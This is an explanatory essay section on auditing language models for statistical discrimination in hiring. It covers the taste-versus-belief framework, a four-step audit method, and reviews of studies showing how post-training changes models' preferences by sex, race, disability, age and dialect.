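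For population facts, the order and the developers' rules require much the same thing, and a model that denied a real difference between groups would violate all of them. On depictions, the order criticizes a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, and the same standard of historical accuracy would rule that out. The order is less clear about how to depict an invented truck driver. It criticizes manipulating racial or sexual representation, but any way of choosing the driver's sex, including always picking the more likely one, produces some pattern of representation.

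None of these documents specifies how a base rate should affect an estimate about a person. The order demands truthful analysis, which seems to favour reporting 69 percent for the man and 50 percent for the woman. But it also opposes discrimination by race or sex, and does not specify whether giving two people different estimates from the same evidence is discrimination.

The sharpest disagreement is over recommendations. In Wang and colleagues' questions about entering an occupation, the correct answer is sometimes that Black Americans should get extra help. A federal agency could well consider a model ideologically biased if it gave this answer unprompted. Outside a multiple-choice test, a model could avoid the problem by reporting how many Black Americans work in the occupation, describing what the law allows and explaining which values lead people to different conclusions.

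## Auditing a language model for statistical discrimination

A hiring model trained on supervisors' ratings is accurate if it predicts those ratings. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, a language model instead learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, so its label is whatever the writer put next. A model can predict text extremely well and still be wrong about people, because writers don't mention things in proportion to how often they happen.

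Suppose 5 percent of pilots are women, and writers state a pilot's sex half the time for women but only 1 percent of the time for men. For every 100 pilots in the text, writers identify 2.5 as women and 0.95 as men. A perfect predictor of this text would therefore give a 72 percent chance that a pilot whose sex is stated is a woman. That figure is calibrated to the text but is 67 percentage points higher than the actual share of pilots who are women. If the text also includes official statistics, the same model may give the correct share when asked for it. Pretraining doesn't force the two answers to agree, because they are predictions about different kinds of sentence.

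Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, using instructions, examples and human or automated ratings. It rewards the answers that developers and raters prefer, so the model's output need not match the frequencies in the text it was first trained to predict.

The people that assistants invent don't match the real workforce. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared fictional workers in 41 occupations with US labour statistics. The models wrote too few women into mostly male occupations and too many into mostly female ones. At the median occupation, where about 36 percent of workers are women, the models' share of women was 6.1 percentage points too low. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found a different distortion in stories about 106 occupations. Women made up more than 80 percent of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did in only five. In *Measuring Stereotype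 and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 95.2 percent of the men it invented engineers. These are older models, and a model that writes such stories might still give the correct rates if asked, but an auditor can't treat a model's output as a sample of the population.

### Why unequal treatment does not reveal its source

An auditor may find that a model treats a man and a woman with identical applications differently. The model may be relying on an accurate belief about men and women, a false one, or something unrelated to performance. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2025) shows that an observer cannot identify the cause from unequal treatment alone.

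The earlier hiring example makes the problem concrete. An employer believes that ability in group A averages 100 and that the test has a reliability of 0.5, and hires members of A whose predicted ability is at least 105. That means a score of 110. The same employer hires members of group B only if they score 120. At least three explanations fit:

| | Believed average | Believed reliability of the test | Predicted ability required | Score needed on one test | Average score needed on four tests |
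|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 0.5 | 105 | 110 | 106.25 |
| Group B, if the employer dislikes B | 100 | 0.5 | 110 | 120 | 112.5 |
| Group B, if the employer thinks B less able | 90 | 0.5 | 105 | 120 | 108.75 |
| Group B, if the employer trusts the test less for B | 100 | 0.25 | 105 | 120 | 108.75 |

A researcher who knows how the groups really perform can still misjudge why an employer treats them differently. If both groups average 100, a researcher who assumes that employers have accurate beliefs will conclude that this employer is prejudiced, when it may only be misinformed. If B really averages 90, an employer who dislikes B and wrongly believes the groups are equal will look like an accurate statistical discriminator.

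With four tests instead of one, the extra score that B needs falls from 10 points to 6.25 if the cause is dislike, and to 2.5 if it is either belief (last column of the table). With unlimited tests, it would fall to 5 for dislike and to zero for either belief. Varying the amount of evidence can therefore separate dislike from the two beliefs, but it can't separate the beliefs from each other or show whether either is true. The added evidence also has to be of the same kind. An employer might think that degrees reveal more about one group and test scores more about the other. If so, adding a degree to a test score would change both the amount of evidence and how much it reveals about one group relative to the other.

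Bohren and colleagues tested these ideas in an experiment, which they describe fully in a 2019 working paper of the same title. They recruited 589 people in the United States and India to answer 50 maths questions online, and another 577 to act as employers. Each employer saw 20 workers' profiles, which gave age, sex, country and details such as a favourite film, but no scores, and stated the most they would pay to hire each worker. Employers earned one cent for every question their worker had answered correctly, so the offers and the scores are on the same scale. Afterwards the employers estimated each group's average score.

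| Comparison | Difference in pay offered (cents) | Difference in correct answers | Difference employers believed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men minus women | +1.05 | +3.32 | +1.89 |
| Indians minus Americans | +2.14 | −0.65 | +2.72 |
| Aged 33 or under minus older | +0.54 | +0.37 | +1.84 |

Employers believed that Indians would get 2.72 more answers right than Americans, though Indians actually did slightly worse. This false belief more than explains why employers offered Indians more. After accounting for it, employers favoured Americans by 0.58 cents. A researcher who had only the pay and the scores would instead infer a prejudice against Americans. That researcher would also infer a preference for women worth 2.27 cents, because women's pay was closer to men's than their scores were. The estimate falls to 0.84 cents when employers' beliefs replace the true scores.

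The experimenters then told employers the true averages and asked them to make wage offers for ten more workers. The premium for Indians halved, to 1.07 cents. The gap between men and women grew from 1.05 to 1.69 cents, because employers had underestimated the real difference. This increase was only marginally significant in the simplest comparison but clearer with more controls. Correcting false beliefs can therefore widen a gap. Some employers may also have changed their offers because they guessed what the experimenters wanted.

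Bohren and colleagues found that fewer than 7 percent of empirical economics papers on discrimination considered that the beliefs involved might be false.

### A four-step audit

Auditors can apply the same methods to a language model, but they need to define "taste" and "belief" differently, because a model has no dislikes and people disagree about whether it has beliefs. "Taste" can mean any effect of a group label that persists however much evidence an application contains, and "belief" can mean a group rate that the model outputs or that can be inferred from its decisions.

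1. **Vary only the group.** Copy each application and change nothing but the cue to group membership. If the model compares two candidates, swap their order in half the trials. Measure the gap by how much extra evidence, such as points on a test, cancels the effect of the label.
2. **Vary the amount of individual evidence.** Give the model one, four and then 16 results from the same kind of test, and measure the gap each time.
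3. **Ask for the group rates.** In separate conversations, ask in several wordings how the groups differ on the outcome, and compare the answers with official figures.
4. **Supply the true rates.** Repeat the first step with those figures in the prompt and see whether the decisions move.

The possible sources predict different results:

| Step | Taste | Accurate belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
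| Vary only the group | A gap | A gap | A gap |
| Add evidence of the same kind | The gap shrinks but stays above zero | The gap shrinks toward zero | The gap shrinks toward zero |
| Ask for the group rates | The stated rates don't explain the gap | The stated rates explain the gap and match the record | The stated rates explain the gap but not the record |
| Supply the true rates | Little change | Little change | The gap moves to what the true rates imply |

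A real model may combine all three, so the auditor should estimate how much of the gap each accounts for.

Finding a true rate is often the hardest part of an audit. Governments publish figures on who works in an occupation and what they earn, but seldom on how well each group does the job. An auditor may have to use an outcome that is better recorded, such as loan default or staying in a job for a year, and check whether errors in those records differ by group.

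The rate a model states in one conversation may also be unrelated to its decision in another. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) measures stated beliefs and decisions in the same task. Ten models play a game in which another participant, described for example as Black, reports the colour of a chip drawn from an urn. Each model decides whether to discard the report and states how reliable the report is. If a model rated two participants' reports equally reliable but discarded one participant's more often, its stated belief could not explain the difference.

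Supplying true rates draws attention to the group, a drawback that Bohren and colleagues point out for human decision-makers. In a language model, it might also trigger a general tendency towards equal treatment, as the debiasing prompts did in the tests of difference awareness. The auditor can check for this by using invented rates in some copies of the prompt, with some favouring one group and some the other. If decisions move the same way whatever the rates are, the model is reacting to the topic rather than the rates.

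All the hiring audits discussed below carry out some form of the first step, and one partly carries out the second. None compares a model's estimates about groups with official figures or tests whether the true rates change its decisions.

### How post-training changes hiring choices

The audit that goes furthest into causes is *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026). It tests 29 models across 177 occupations that account for nearly half of US employment. Twenty of the models were post-trained, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nine were only pretrained.

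For each occupation, the researchers generated 100 candidates from labour-market data, with known amounts of education, experience and skill. They wrote each candidate's résumé in eight versions, one for every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not. Each version stated these attributes in a block near the top. Each model chose between two résumés 70,800 times. A regression on those choices estimated how much weight the models gave to each qualification and to each group label.

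Among otherwise identical candidates, post-trained models selected women 13 percent more often than men, Black candidates 8 percent more often than white candidates, and disabled candidates 6 percent less often than candidates without a disability. In a direct choice between two candidates who differed in only one of these traits, the models would pick the woman about 53 times in 100, the Black candidate 52 times and the disabled candidate 48 times. All 20 models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates, while the effect of disability varied more from model to model.

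These effects can seem large or small depending on the comparison. The advantage for women was worth about as much as a year of education but less than three months of work experience, because the models gave experience much more weight than education.

Pretrained models favored and penalized the same groups, but only by 2 to 3 percent. To isolate the effect of post-training, Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with their pretrained versions. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396 percent and for Black candidates by 413 percent, and increased the disability penalty by 152 percent.

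Those percentages exaggerate how far post-training shifted the models' priorities. The pretrained models chose almost at random, so nothing on the résumé had much effect. Post-training also increased the weight on every qualification, by between 235 and 352 percent. Dividing each group effect by the weight on experience gives its value in months of work experience:

| Group | Pretrained | Post-trained |
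|---|---|---|
| Women | +3.3 months | +3.8 months |
| Black candidates | +2.4 months | +2.9 months |
| Disabled candidates | −4.4 months | −2.6 months |

Relative to experience, education, grades and both measures of skill, the two advantages grew modestly and the disability penalty shrank. The larger percentages still matter when candidates are equally qualified, because the label can then decide the choice. But post-training mainly made the models respond to the résumé, including the parts they should ignore.

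Results in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) fit this reading. The study gave people and models descriptions of job candidates with randomly varied traits. For one Mistral and two Llama models, a college degree made almost no difference before post-training but a large difference afterwards, as it did for people. A candidate's sex made no significant difference to these models before post-training, but afterwards they rated men slightly lower than women, while people showed no significant difference by sex.

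Wang and colleagues also examined the effect of missing evidence. Some candidates had no work experience, and omitting that section also removed the descriptions of their general skills. For these candidates, the post-trained models' advantage for women fell from about 15 to 10 percent, and the disability penalty rose from about 7 to 11 percent. The advantage for Black candidates also fell, but not significantly. The comparison of matched pairs, however, found that post-training introduced a penalty for all three groups.

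This looks like statistical discrimination based on low expectations of these groups, but low expectations of women would lead a model to prefer men, and women kept an advantage even without experience. Something else must favour women, perhaps a direct effect of the label or an inference that a woman needed more ability than a man to earn the same credentials. The models gave all three groups more credit for the same general skills, which is consistent with the second explanation.

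Removing candidates' work experience can't show which explanation is right. Unlike deleting three of four test scores, deleting a work history removes several kinds of evidence at once, and the absence is itself informative. The candidates are also fictional, so there is no record of their job performance. Wang and colleagues therefore leave open whether the models' inferences about groups are accurate.

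The researchers suggest that disabled candidates fare worse because post-training data contain less about them. In the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, an open model, conversations supporting equal standing were 34 percent less common for disability than for gender and 40 percent less common than for race. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence covers only three groups in one model's data, and the researchers did not test whether retraining a model with more such examples would remove the penalty.

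Their comparison with human employers is rougher. They cite a review of experiments in several countries, which found that employers give Black applicants 32 percent fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants. In a large experiment with Fortune 500 firms, however, the difference was only about 9 percent. Those employers also saw names on ordinary applications, whereas the models had to choose between two people whose résumés stated their race, sex and disability status.

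### Why audits disagree

Other audits find gaps in other directions, sometimes for what appears to be the same model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of matched profiles for real US job postings. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, and the model judged each candidate separately, answering yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, said yes to white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) reports a similar gap among employers, whose responses were 2.1 points lower for distinctively Black names in a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications.

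None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 was also the only model that clearly favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested for a gap by sex favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training explain the reversal. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and no pretrained versions. GPT-3.5 had also been through post-training, so post-training by itself doesn't produce a preference for women or Black candidates.

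The size of the gap also depends on the question asked. Changing the name altered GPT-3.5's answer in only 5.8 percent of the pairs. Where the answer changed, the white-sounding name got the interview in 953 pairs and the Black-sounding name in 443. An auditor could report this as a gap of 2 percentage points across all pairs, or say that the white-sounding name won in 68 percent of the pairs where the name mattered. A format that forces a choice between similar candidates makes the name matter more often, so its results look more like the second figure.

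In an extreme case, *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) gave six mid-sized open models 332,044 Indian job advertisements and asked whether an equally qualified "Mr. X" or "Ms. X" should get an interview. There was no résumé, so the models could use only the job and the candidates' sex. One model chose the woman 1.4 percent of the time and another 87.3 percent. If a model always gives its most likely answer, a 51 to 49 preference becomes 100 to 0 in its answers, so such figures are a poor measure of how strong a preference is.

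The rest of the prompt can matter as much as the model. Llama 3.1 chose the woman 41 percent of the time by default. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told it to adopt a disagreeable personality, it chose her 11 percent of the time, and when they gave it a personality very open to new experience, it chose her more than 95 percent of the time. An employer could therefore change the result by adding a sentence about the recruiter's character, even if the information about the candidates stayed the same.

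The job and the supporting documents also affect the results. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, used real applications from 801 people who wanted to teach in a Texas school district. The researchers changed the names, pronouns and other cues, then had eight older models summarise each application and rate it from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and mostly rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than white ones. One of the models was GPT-3.5, although it favoured men and white-sounding names in the audit by Gao and colleagues. GPT-3.5's result in the school study held when the researchers reworded the prompts, removed the summary or told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines. Those checks show that the result is stable within one setting, but it may not apply to other jobs.

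Some screening systems use a language model to convert résumés and job descriptions into lists of numbers, then retrieve the résumés closest to the job. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) simulated this kind of screening in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* and found significant discrimination in some systems, especially against Black men. Post-training that shapes an assistant's answers may do little to reduce this discrimination, because these systems don't generate answers.

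The cue used to signal race can reverse an audit's result. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on yes-or-no questions about short texts. When biographies differed only in the name, all 19 models rated people with Black-sounding names as more hireable than people with white-sounding names, by 3 points on average. When self-introductions had the same content but differed in dialect, all 19 rated writers of African American Vernacular English as less hireable than writers of standard American English, by 31 points on average.

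Dialect therefore acts as a strong proxy, and removing names from applications would leave it in place. One could defend a low rating for "professional tone" as a description of the text, since many workplaces expect standard English. That defence does not apply to rating the writer less intelligent, as 16 of the 19 models did. The size of the dialect effect is less certain than its direction, because the experiment used only 15 pairs of introductions.

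Törnberg's ratings of names also come closest to the third step of the audit. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black-sounding names as less self-disciplined, yet all 19 rated them as more hireable. If hireability depended on beliefs about character, the two ratings would normally move together. The mismatch suggests that post-training taught the models to favour these names in hiring questions without changing the underlying stereotypes. Törnberg proposes that developers corrected the bias that is easiest to audit.

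Side-by-side comparison can make dialect bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning in the two dialects. When the models saw both tweets together, the difference in ratings generally grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show the increase. Training a Llama model to give both tweets the same score reduced some gaps and widened others.

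Models can also respond to signs of identity in how users phrase their questions. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that models recommended lower salaries for non-white job applicants and higher salaries for women than for men. A company that tested only names could miss this. It should audit the exact model, prompt and documents it plans to use, with every cue that real applications are likely to contain.

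### When employers use similar models

An applicant rejected by one biased employer can usually apply to another. But if every employer screens with similar models, the next one may reject them for the same reason.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models from different developers, each in a pretrained and a post-trained version. For each of 760 job vacancies in 76 occupations, the model chose between two generated candidates. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date to signal race, sex and age.

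The most consistent bias was against older candidates. Every post-trained model was less likely to choose candidates over 45 than candidates under 35, by between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points. Post-training lowered the older candidates' chances by 3.6 points on average, and lowered them in eight of the ten models.

Post-training also raised the chances of Black candidates and women by 1 to 1.5 points. The change for Black candidates came almost entirely from two models that had been biased against them before post-training. The effect was weaker and less uniform than the one Wang and colleagues found, possibly because their résumés stated race and sex outright, while the résumés here indicated them only through names.

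Part of the age penalty may arise because models infer that older candidates have been out of work, since the researchers made the graduation date earlier without adding jobs to the candidate's history. Some models might also associate age with lower productivity, accurately or not. Supplying performance figures by age, as in the fourth step of the audit, would help distinguish these explanations.

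To measure how often the models rejected the same candidates, Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival in most trials. If each model had decided by an independent coin toss, about 1 percent of candidates would have been excluded. The actual share was 5.6 percent with pretrained models and 17.3 percent with post-trained ones.

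Most of the increase came from greater agreement about qualifications, not shared bias. Post-trained models were better at matching candidates to jobs, so they more often rejected the same weak matches. But bias still affected who was excluded. Among post-trained models, the exclusion rate was 20.1 percent for older candidates and 14.5 percent for younger ones.

These rates probably overstate what would happen in a real labour market. All ten models compared each candidate with the same rival for the same job, whereas a real applicant can try different jobs and meet different competition. Still, the experiment shows that an employer who buys a model from another developer may not get an independent assessment. An auditor also can't treat agreement among models as evidence that their predictions about a group are accurate, because the models may have learned the same mistake from similar data.

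An employer that audits only its own system cannot detect this problem. Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standard tests across firms and measure how closely their systems' biases match. They also suggest that firms build their own post-training data instead of relying on the same public datasets. This might make the models' mistakes less alike, but it would not by itself make any one model more accurate.
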